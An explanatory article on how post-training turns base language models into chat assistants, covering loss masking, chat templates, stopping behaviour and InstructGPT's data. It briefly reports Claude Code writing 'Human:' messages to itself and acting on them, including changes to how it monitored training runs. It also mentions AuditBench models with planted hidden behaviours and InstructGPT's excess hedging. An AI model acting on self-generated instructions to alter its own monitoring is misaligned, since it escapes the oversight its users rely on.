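# How post-training makes a language model converse: from human-written answers to simulated users

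## What does a language model do before it is trained to converse?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the beginning of a passage. It writes by adding one piece after another. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary documents, such as web pages, books and computer code. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it. Later training, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour so that it replies to people instead of continuing their text.

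### Predicting the next token

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment such as "ing". At every position in a training text, the model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training software compares this forecast with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also known as weights) so that the real token would have received a little more probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

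L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens in the text, and θ stands for the parameters. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum; with a probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6. To write new text, the program picks a token from the forecast, appends it and makes the next forecast from the longer text.

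Developers can use so much text for this because nobody has to label it; the text contains the right answer at every position. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and a trillion tokens of text fill about 3 to 5 terabytes.

Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. A model can predict the solution reliably only if it has learned how to multiply. To predict a forum discussion, it needs some representation of the people taking part, their aims and their ways of writing. A base model can therefore have a good deal of skill, but nothing in its training distinguishes a request from any other text.

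Suppose someone gives a base model the single line "What is the capital of Australia?" In a conversation, "Canberra" would come next, but a quiz sheet would more likely continue with other questions, such as "What is the largest desert in the world?" and "Which country has the most time zones?" A base model may well write those questions instead of the answer, and they are a reasonable prediction of how the document continues.

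OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) records what GPT-3, then the company's main language model, wrote when prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the request were text on some random webpage.

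The difference can be subtler when the prompt is half a sentence. Lambert compares two models on the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, treated the fragment as a question. It wrote a complete sentence about Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

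### How a prompt alone makes a rough assistant

Because a base model continues documents, a user can get an answer from it by supplying a document in which an answer comes next. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried this at the AI company Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They put fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of the user's message. Each conversation was between a human and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any of its tests. The user's message followed under the label "Human:", and the model then wrote the text under the label "Assistant:". After fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, the model was most likely to continue the document with another one.

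The model finished its reply by writing "Human:" again, and the software stopped generating there. Without the stop, the model went on to write the human's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!", because a base model predicts the whole transcript, including the user's messages. These made-up thanks distorted one of the experiments by lowering the measured toxicity of the text more than the prompt itself did, so the team had to block them.

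The team tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the main test, they wrote about two hundred comparisons between a better and a worse response, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. The prompt raised accuracy and made it increase more steeply with model size. Accuracy rose on the harmlessness items too, although none of the prompt's fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening passage was toxic, the reduction grew with model size. On programming tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse, presumably because it confused them, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did somewhat better with it.

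These results deserve some caution, because the same group wrote the prompt and the two hundred comparisons, and an automatic detector with known biases scored the toxicity. Human testers also did not compare the prompted model with a bare base model, because a bare model would hardly ever have kept to the dialogue format. In the closest comparison, paid testers preferred the full prompt to one with a single example conversation only about 53 to 56 percent of the time, which suggests that thirteen of the fourteen conversations added fairly little.

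Prompting also has limits. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model would only imitate an assistant that seems honest, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. OpenAI compared prompting with training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of its trained model, InstructGPT, to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 prompted with examples about 71 percent of the time.

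Researchers who study base models still use the method, because these models have no assistant persona of their own. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, uses a prompt with a few examples to elicit a character from base models.

### Training the prompt into the weights

A long prompt takes up space and computation. The models of Askell and colleagues could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the fourteen conversations in the prompt left only about 1,500 for anything else. The computer also had to process those conversations with every request.

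Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations has a different effect from putting them in its prompt. The researchers illustrated this with a model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt, which will predict 64 next. A model trained on that sequence learns instead that texts of this kind exist, so it will start a new text at the beginning rather than at 64. In their notation, a prompt C gives access to P(X|C), the probability of a text X given that C came before it. Fine-tuning on C instead shifts P(X), the model's general distribution over text, towards texts that look like C.

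Their solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the forecasts that the original model makes with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when the two agree.

The team took text samples, half from general pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange. They put the fourteen conversations in front of each sample and ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the result. For every position, they stored the fifty most probable next tokens with their probabilities and grouped all other tokens into a fifty-first option. Then they trained models of every size, including the 52-billion-parameter model itself, to reproduce these probabilities from the sample alone,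 so nobody had to write new answers for this step.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests and reduced toxicity by a similar amount. Testers preferred the prompted version about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. But much of distillation's advantage over simple fine-tuning on the conversations disappeared once the researchers added a short prompt of two conversations at the time of use.

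### The order of the training stages

Developers now rely on a sequence of training stages, each of which starts from the model that the previous one produced.

1. Pretraining, on trillions of tokens of general text, gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge.
2. Midtraining continues with next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mixture, often heavy in code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. It strengthens abilities that the later stages draw on.
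3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the answers in a set of example conversations, which a chat template writes out in a fixed format. After this stage the model replies to a question by default, with no need for a prompt full of examples.
4. Preference training and reinforcement learning go beyond copying examples. Preference training makes the better of two answers more probable, and reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that score well, for example because a piece of code passes its tests.

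Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining used runs of 100 billion tokens, and the model then trained on another 100 billion to learn to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine days, including repeated trials with different settings.

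That is about a sixth of the calendar time. OpenAI said that post-training InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining. The two figures measure different things and are only loosely comparable, but developers have clearly been moving more of the work into the later stages, a trend Lambert also describes.

Midtraining is the least clearly defined of the four stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining now also overlaps with SFT. For example, the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in its midtraining mixture.

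*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a midtraining run at NVIDIA that used 500 billion tokens. A tenth of the tokens came from records of AI agents working on software and other tasks. The team put these records in the model's chat template, so the model is trained on the format of assistant conversations before SFT begins.

In a smaller trial, the team gave three versions of one model the same SFT and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The version without midtraining solved 59.7 percent, the version midtrained on natural data alone solved 60.5 percent, and the version midtrained on data that included the agent records solved 63.5 percent. The team still limits the records to 10–15 percent of the mixture, because too much training on SFT-like data can reduce what the model later gains from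 reinforcement learning.

### Base models that have already met chatbots

GPT-3 can fairly be described as a base model that has processed only documents written by and for people. That description fits newer models less well, because people have posted many chatbot transcripts on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and pretraining datasets include them.

It's hard to say how many transcripts of conversations with AI are in a model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a filter for text about AI, which flagged 9.30 percent of its pretraining set and 7.88 percent of its midtraining set. But the filter also caught general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so transcripts must be a smaller share.

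An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, suggests what a model absorbs from them. It prompted the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, with one line announcing a conversation between a human and a named chatbot, and collected fifty continuations for each of three names. Many were incoherent, but others were plausible chats, complete with the stock disclaimer that an AI language model has no feelings. One line was thus sometimes enough to set up an assistant, a task for which Askell and colleagues had used fourteen conversations in 2021.

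Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested several base models more systematically. They gave each one 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding format, and a judge model classified each output as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and they call it a "nearly pure base model". It is a close relative of the model in the LessWrong experiment, so a base model can evidently learn the chatbot format without using it by default.

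The developers of Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer data from a chat model in its pretraining, so stray web transcripts are probably not the main explanation in Qwen's case. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on questions and answers joined into single texts. That remains a hypothesis, but the scores fit it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent with the question alone and 23.8 percent with four worked examples before it. Such examples turn an older base model into a rough assistant, but they lowered this model's scores. Liu and colleagues therefore advise caution with experiments that start from a Qwen2.5 base model and attribute the results entirely to post-training.

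## How does training on example conversations teach a model to take turns?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the same task as pretraining, predicting the next token, but uses example conversations as the text. Developers usually calculate the training loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model is trained to write answers and end them, but not to write the user's messages.

### Writing a conversation as one sequence

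A chat template is a fixed format that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Most templates put a marker with the speaker's role before each message and an end-of-turn token after it, usually using special tokens that represent the structure of the chat rather than words. Besides the user and assistant roles, many templates have a system role for the developer's instructions and a role for the results of tools such as web search.

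A chat model still works by continuing a document. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* illustrates this with two assistants built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One assistant's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction marks, and the other's puts a role marker before every message. Either model would do much worse with the other's format, because it learned to associate answers with particular tokens.

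Here is a short conversation in a typical template. For simplicity, each word of the answer is one token.

| Part of the sequence | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| What is the capital of Australia? | No |
| End-of-turn token | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| It | Yes |
| is | Yes |
| Canberra | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | Yes |

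When someone uses the finished assistant, the software supplies the text up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without that marker, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it. The model never has to produce the marker, so there is little reason to train it to do so.

### The masked loss

The loss mask records which tokens count. It gives each token x_t a value m_t, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is then the pretraining formula with the masked tokens left out:

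L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

N is the number of tokens counted in the loss. The masked tokens stay in the sequence, so each prediction of an answer token still depends on the question, but training doesn't correct the model's errors in predicting the question.

Suppose the model gives "It", "is" and "Canberra" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, and gives the end-of-turn token only 0.1. The loss is

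(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 ≈ 1.15

The end token accounts for half of the total loss. If training raises its probability to 0.9 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged, its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.11 and the average falls to about 0.60. (A real update would change all four probabilities at once.) In a 400-word answer, the same low probability for the end token would add less than 0.006 to the average, so a model can have a low overall loss and still be poor at stopping. But every answer in the data ends with this token, so the model gets many examples to learn from.

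Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, explains how the calculation works in code. The program shifts the sequence by one place so that the target at each position is the next token. It ignores any position whose target is −100. For datasets of messages, the developer must turn on an option to train only on the assistant's words. This is easy to forget, and if the option is off, the model also learns to write user messages.

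### Learning to stop

The program that runs an assistant keeps generating tokens with the model until the end-of-turn token appears, then waits for the person to reply. Askell and colleagues had stopped their prompted model when the label "Human:" appeared. After SFT, the model produces the end-of-turn token itself, because it has learned that this token usually follows a complete answer.

If the model fails to produce the end token, the program keeps generating text, and the model may write the user's next message, as the prompted model did without its stop sequence. The usual mask doesn't directly train the model for this situation, because the token after the assistant's end token belongs to the user's turn and is excluded from the loss.

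*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of models on American bar exam questions, reports that before fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered the question it was given, then invented more questions with their own answer options until it reached the token limit. Fine-tuning reduced the problem.

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach stopping for mundane reasons. Training software often fills out short sequences with padding tokens, which it masks. If the developer uses the end token as padding, the software masks the genuine end tokens too, and the model never learns to produce them. The template and the program that runs the model also have to use the same token to mean "stop". Hugging Face gives Qwen2.5-1.5B as an example where the developer has to set this token by hand.

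Bad examples can teach a model to write the user's turns as well as its own. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, included some that finished an answer and then invented a user reply to it. The team had trained these models with KTO, a form of preference training that uses answers labelled good or bad, and some of the "good" answers contained a user's message. In the worst model, 66.3 percent of responses to a follow-up test contained an invented user turn. After the team fixed the problem, 0.6 percent did. The untrained base model and the tested SFT version did not have this fault, so the bad examples are a convincing explanation.

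In 2026, Young and other users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported on LessWrong that it sometimes wrote a message to itself beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. In Young's cases, the agent was autonomously monitoring training runs, and some of the messages were instructions to change how it monitored them. Commenters suspected garbled role markers or training on user messages, but nobody established the cause.

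*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested whether eleven openly available models could write the user's side of a conversation. The researchers added the marker for a user's turn after an answer, let the model continue, and had a judge model decide whether the result was a genuine reaction to the answer. When the program always picked the most probable token, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced no genuine follow-ups on a set of school mathematics problems. Many outputs repeated the original question or continued in the assistant's voice. With more random sampling, the 27-billion-parameter model produced genuine follow-ups 22 percent of the time, so it still had some ability to write the user's part. Masking the user's turns during training may explain the weak results, but the study did not compare models trained with and without the mask.

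Finally, a model may get stuck repeating a stretch of text and never produce the end token. Each repetition makes the next one more probable. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, measured how often each version fell into such a loop. SFT increased looping in all six models, from an average of 8.2 percent of outputs to 13.8 percent. The test used low-randomness settings that encourage loops, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. A short preference-training stage, aimed at the token where each loop began, then reduced the average to 1.2 percent.

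### Choosing which of the assistant's tokens count

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their templates have extra tags to separate the two. In the *Jais 3* template, an opening tag sets whether the model will reason at length or answer straight away. The software writes this tag when someone uses the model, so the team masked it in training. The model has to produce the closing tag itself, so that tag counts towards the loss. Like the end token, which teaches the model when to stop writing, the closing tag teaches it when to stop reasoning and start answering.

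An error in these markers can break an agent, because the surrounding software uses them to split up the output. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes failures of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the marker that should close the reasoning was missing, the reasoning was run together with the request to use a tool. In one case, a piece of the template became part of the tool's name, and the software rejected the request because no such tool existed.

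In longer conversations, developers also have to decide which assistant turns count toward the loss. The Jais team included every assistant turn, including the instructions that the model sends to tools. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a programming model from the software company JetBrains. The loss covered every assistant turn for the instruct version, which answers directly, but only the last answer and its reasoning for the thinking version, which reasons first.

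The difference has to do with what happens to old reasoning. Young found that many templates delete the reasoning from earlier answers once the user sends a new message, although newer Claude models keep it by default. XTuner, another training program, treats training data the same way. According to its *Chat Template Description*, it removes all the reasoning except the last piece and masks every answer except the last. Without the masking, the model would also train on earlier answers whose reasoning had been removed.

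Kojic and colleagues split each conversation into as many as five examples, each ending with a different answer, so that the model learns from earlier answers as well as the last. This takes more computation because the early messages are repeated across examples. The thinking version trained on about 167 billion tokens and the instruct version on 47 billion, though the written-out reasoning accounts for part of that gap.

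### Giving the user's words a small weight

Training can give some tokens only partial weight in the loss. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters. The assistant's tokens had full weight and the prompt tokens had a weight of 0.2, so an error in predicting a prompt token counted a fifth as much as an equal error in predicting an answer token.

Teke took this idea from *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the mask's zeros and ones with a weight λ_p for prompt tokens and a weight λ_r for response tokens. Both weights ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The researchers fine-tuned five models on three datasets with every combination of weights except both zero, for a total of 525 training runs. The standard choice, λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1, never had the best average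 score across the five benchmarks. The best combination scored about 6.55 percent higher than the standard choice in relative terms, with gains for individual models and datasets ranging from 0.45 to 20.25 percent.

That average probably overstates what a developer should expect. It compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen after the benchmark scores were known, and some of the 35 would have scored higher by luck. The best weight for prompt tokens was zero in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Many of the gains came with a response weight below 1, which Teke did not use.

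Teke's own results don't show whether the prompt weight helps, either. Three runs of a later recipe, identical except for their random starting conditions, scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. The last fourteen versions of the model, across all recipes, ranged only from 75 to 82. With that much noise, a modest benefit from the prompt weight would be undetectable. The case for masking the user's words completely is therefore weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests, but no single replacement reliably does better.

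### Packing and replay

Conversations vary in length, but training is most efficient when sequences are the same length. Developers therefore pack several conversations into one sequence. Teke fitted 154,506 conversations into 39,105 sequences, about four in each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes using sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

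Packing puts unrelated conversations next to each other, so an answer in one could depend on a question from another. The Jais team prevented this by blocking attention between conversations. Attention is the mechanism through which a prediction draws on earlier tokens. The team's packing program also kept each conversation whole, and the team removed the 6,917 conversations (0.03 percent of the total) that were too long for a sequence of 131,072 tokens.

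Teams also differ in how many passes they make over the data. The Jais team made one, while Teke and the Mellum team each made three. Yang and colleagues got their best results after about one and a half.

Some developers mix older training text into SFT as well, which they call replay. It made up 15 percent of the training for Teke's model and 25 percent for Jais 3, where the team wanted to protect abilities the models already had. (Jais 3 started from models that had already been through post-training, so it had more to lose than a base model would.)

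Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help with the new task too. They trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss on it. The benefit was largest when pretraining had included little or none of the new material.

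They also tried replay on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. It improved web navigation by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. For web navigation, the replayed text was itself instruction data, from collections such as UltraChat, a large set of model-written conversations. These gains are smaller than those in the controlled experiment, but replay adds only a little under a fifth to the number of training steps when it makes up 15 percent of the training data.

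### What the objective makes the model imitate

Suppose that 70 percent of the example answers to the question about Australia begin with "It" and 30 percent with "Canberra". The model gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving "It" a probability of exactly 0.7. If it gave "It" 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.01, the loss would rise to about 1.39, because the answers that begin with "Canberra" would become very costly. More generally, for whole answers,

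average loss = H(q) + D_KL( q ‖ p_θ )

where q is the distribution of answers in the data and p_θ the model's. H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the writers are, and training can't change it. The second term is the divergence that also appears in context distillation. It reaches zero when the model gives every answer the probability it has in the data.

Even a well-trained model's loss stays above zero, partly because the model makes errors and partly because there are many reasonable ways to word an answer. In *Jais 3*, the largest model's average loss over the counted tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.53. A loss of 0.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.59 for the correct token.

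The loss formula has no term for truth or usefulness. If a tenth of the writers thought that Australia's capital was Sydney, the model would get its lowest loss by giving that answer a probability of 10 percent. In practice, the model's probabilities never match the data exactly, because it also has knowledge from pretraining and sees a limited number of examples. Developers can make the program favour the most probable tokens when it generates text, which suppresses rare mistakes but makes common ones more frequent.

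Teke gives examples of what a small model picks up from its training data, which in this case included short stories written by larger models. In a handful of samples, the model wrote stories of about 220 tokens even when asked for two sentences. One answer from an early version also repeated training text word for word.

The same project shows how much a model's answers can depend on the wording of a request. To make an early version refuse questions about dangerous chemicals, Teke added training examples built from the same request template as the safety test. The next version passed 64 of 64 trials. When Teke rephrased the requests, it passed only 34, and it refused one question about making sarin but answered another. After training on examples with 24 to 68 phrasings for each chemical, the model again passed all 64 trials, this time on phrasings that were not in the training data.

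Developers don't always know which habits a model will pick up from their data. In early runs without examples about its identity, Mellum 2 consistently introduced itself as an assistant from Google. Kojic and colleagues had used no Google models to generate their training data, and they do not explain where the habit came from. They added a small set of conversations in which the assistant gives its correct name, and repeated each one three times in the training mixture.

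## Who wrote the first example answers, and what were they told to write?

The first large instruction-tuning datasets reused older research tests, and most of their answers were short labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers to the kinds of requests its customers made. AI companies still pay people for this work in 2026, but many are now lawyers, doctors or screenwriters, and much of what they write is criteria for judging answers.

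### Old tests rewritten as instructions

By 2021, researchers had built hundreds of datasets for testing language software on single tasks, such as translating a sentence or telling a good review from a bad one. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and colleagues at Google used templates to turn 62 of these datasets into instructions. For example, a dataset might pair the film review "Slow start, superb ending" with the label "positive". Adding the template "Is this review positive or negative?" before the review makes an instruction, and the label serves as the answer. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset but no new answers.

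They trained a model with 137 billion parameters on the result and named it FLAN. To find out whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets by type of task and excluded the type they wanted to test from the training data. FLAN still beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Sanh and colleagues used a similar method to train T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). T0 had only 11 billion parameters but often matched or beat GPT-3.

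A drawback of training an assistant on these datasets is that they favour tasks with one short, correct answer, because researchers usually design tests that a program can score. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that about 57 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers asked the model to write something or brainstorm, and only about 18 percent were classification tasks or questions. One of the paper's illustrative requests, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", has no labelled answer in any dataset.

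The OpenAI team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of the two collections. On customers' requests, its contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. InstructGPT had also been through reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed to the data alone. A fairer comparison is with the model that OpenAI trained only on its contractors' demonstrations, about 13,000 of them. The contractors preferred the FLAN version to that model 29.8 percent of the time and the T0 version 26.8 percent of the time.

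So on these requests, a small set of relevant examples worked better than a million less relevant ones. More FLAN examples would probably not have helped, since the FLAN version's score on an automatic measure of quality stopped rising after about 400,000. But the requests came from OpenAI's own customers, and the judges were its own contractors. The InstructGPT paper suggests combining both types of data so that a model can follow the widest range of instructions.

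### How OpenAI chose its contractors

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates took a screening test with four parts, which the InstructGPT paper describes in an appendix:

1. They flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared these flags with their own.
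2. They ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again checked how far the candidates agreed with them.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers marked on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a broad range of knowledge.

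The researchers aimed for 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and a mark of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by judgement. A test like this is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also favours people who already agree with the researchers, which matters when asking whose preferences the model learned.

### Where the requests came from

OpenAI needed requests before its contractors could write answers. GPT-3's customers seldom sent plain instructions because GPT-3 was bad at following them, so the contractors wrote the first requests too. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several example questions and answers attached, and others were based on the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

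OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in early 2021. People could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the company's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Because this model followed instructions, customers began writing them, and the team collected what they wrote. It kept no more than about 200 requests from each customer and removed personal information from the training set.

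The InstructGPT paper gives these numbers of training requests for each stage:

| Stage | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

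Nearly nine tenths of the demonstrations answered requests that contractors had invented. Real customers became the main source of requests only in the later stages. The total of 12,725 demonstrations also overstates their variety, because when a contractor had written one instruction with several example pairs, the team made several training examples from it by choosing different pairs each time.

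The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (roughly a dozen words) for contractors' requests and 39 tokens for customers' requests. Around 96 percent of the data was in English. InstructGPT was mainly a model for carrying out single instructions, and chat accounted for only 8.4 percent of the requests in the ranking data.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Contractors worked from written guidelines, which changed as the project went on, and they could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truth and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The researchers said truth and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

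The appendix to the InstructGPT paper includes part of the guidelines for that final evaluation. Under these guidelines, a helpful answer uses clear language and addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they phrased it badly. It doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means American football. If the instruction is too confusing, the assistant should ask for clarification. A truthful answer adds no invented details to a summary and corrects false premises. If asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the assistant should say that she didn't, not that the reasons are unclear. A harmless answer treats people with respect, avoids bad real-world advice and contains no sexual or violent material that the user didn't ask for.

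These aims can conflict, and under the guidelines truthfulness and harmlessness usually take priority over helpfulness. A contractor should rate a more helpful answer higher only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, contractors should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

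OpenAI did not apply the same priorities in training, because putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The team thought that the right amount of refusal depends on the product, and that a model might start to refuse innocent requests too. The resulting model, InstructGPT, usually did what it was told. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

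The guidelines may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed a few possibilities.

A guideline affects the model only through the examples that people produce under it. InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few requests of this kind for the model to learn from.

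### What the contractors' work achieved

InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 is for models of equal size. The contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper also reports that InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of cases, and GPT-3 in 41 percent, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on standard tests of social bias.

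The demonstrations account for only part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. Contractors rated the model trained on demonstrations alone above GPT-3 with a good prompt, but the full InstructGPT, which had also learned from the rankings, beat the demonstration-only model 73.4 percent of the time. The SFT loss also tracks what people want only loosely. The team went through the demonstrations sixteen times, and although the loss on unseen demonstrations was getting worse after the first pass, people preferred the answers of the models that had trained for longer.

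The judges had also produced the training data, which could have biased these results. To check, OpenAI hired a second group that had written nothing for the project and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first. The team also tried requests that customers had sent to GPT-3 rather than to InstructGPT, and the results were similar. Both checks make the findings more convincing, but the second group came from the same two suppliers, so its preferences are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

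### Whose preferences the model learned

According to the InstructGPT paper, the contractors' choices directly shaped the model, but the researchers wrote the guidelines and decided the hard cases. Customers determined which requests it was trained on. Those customers were not typical, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. The researchers wrote that they were not claiming any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

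Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22 percent each, followed by Americans at 17 percent. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the split between men and women was fairly even.

Even in this small, screened group, two contractors comparing the same answers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most of the data doesn't show where a second would have chosen differently. Where people disagree, the model learns something like the majority view of the contractors who did the work. The researchers pointed out that this may be bad for text about a minority group, whose members' views might deserve more weight.

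### Playing both sides for ChatGPT

InstructGPT's data consisted mostly of single requests, but a chatbot also has to respond to follow-up messages. According to OpenAI's announcement *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), the company's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form.

Human trainers therefore played ChatGPT's first simulated users. A trainer had to invent someone with a question, answer it as an ideal assistant would, then reply as the user. Even when the loss mask excludes the user's messages, they determine which situations the assistant practises. Because a trainer who writes both parts already knows what the user wants, the invented user is probably clearer and more cooperative than a real one, who may leave out part of the problem or lose patience. OpenAI has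 not released the conversations, so outsiders can't check this.

The trainers could see suggestions from a model while they wrote the assistant's replies. OpenAI did not say how often the trainers used these suggestions.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, a project organised by the non-profit LAION, collected similar data in public from unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality.

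The volunteers built conversations as trees. One person wrote an opening request, and several others wrote alternative replies to it. Volunteers could then add different follow-ups to each reply, writing as the user, and the tree could keep branching. Any path from the opening request to the end of a branch is a complete conversation. Other volunteers rated the messages and ranked the alternative replies, so the same tree provided both demonstrations and comparisons. The dataset has more than 10,000 complete trees.

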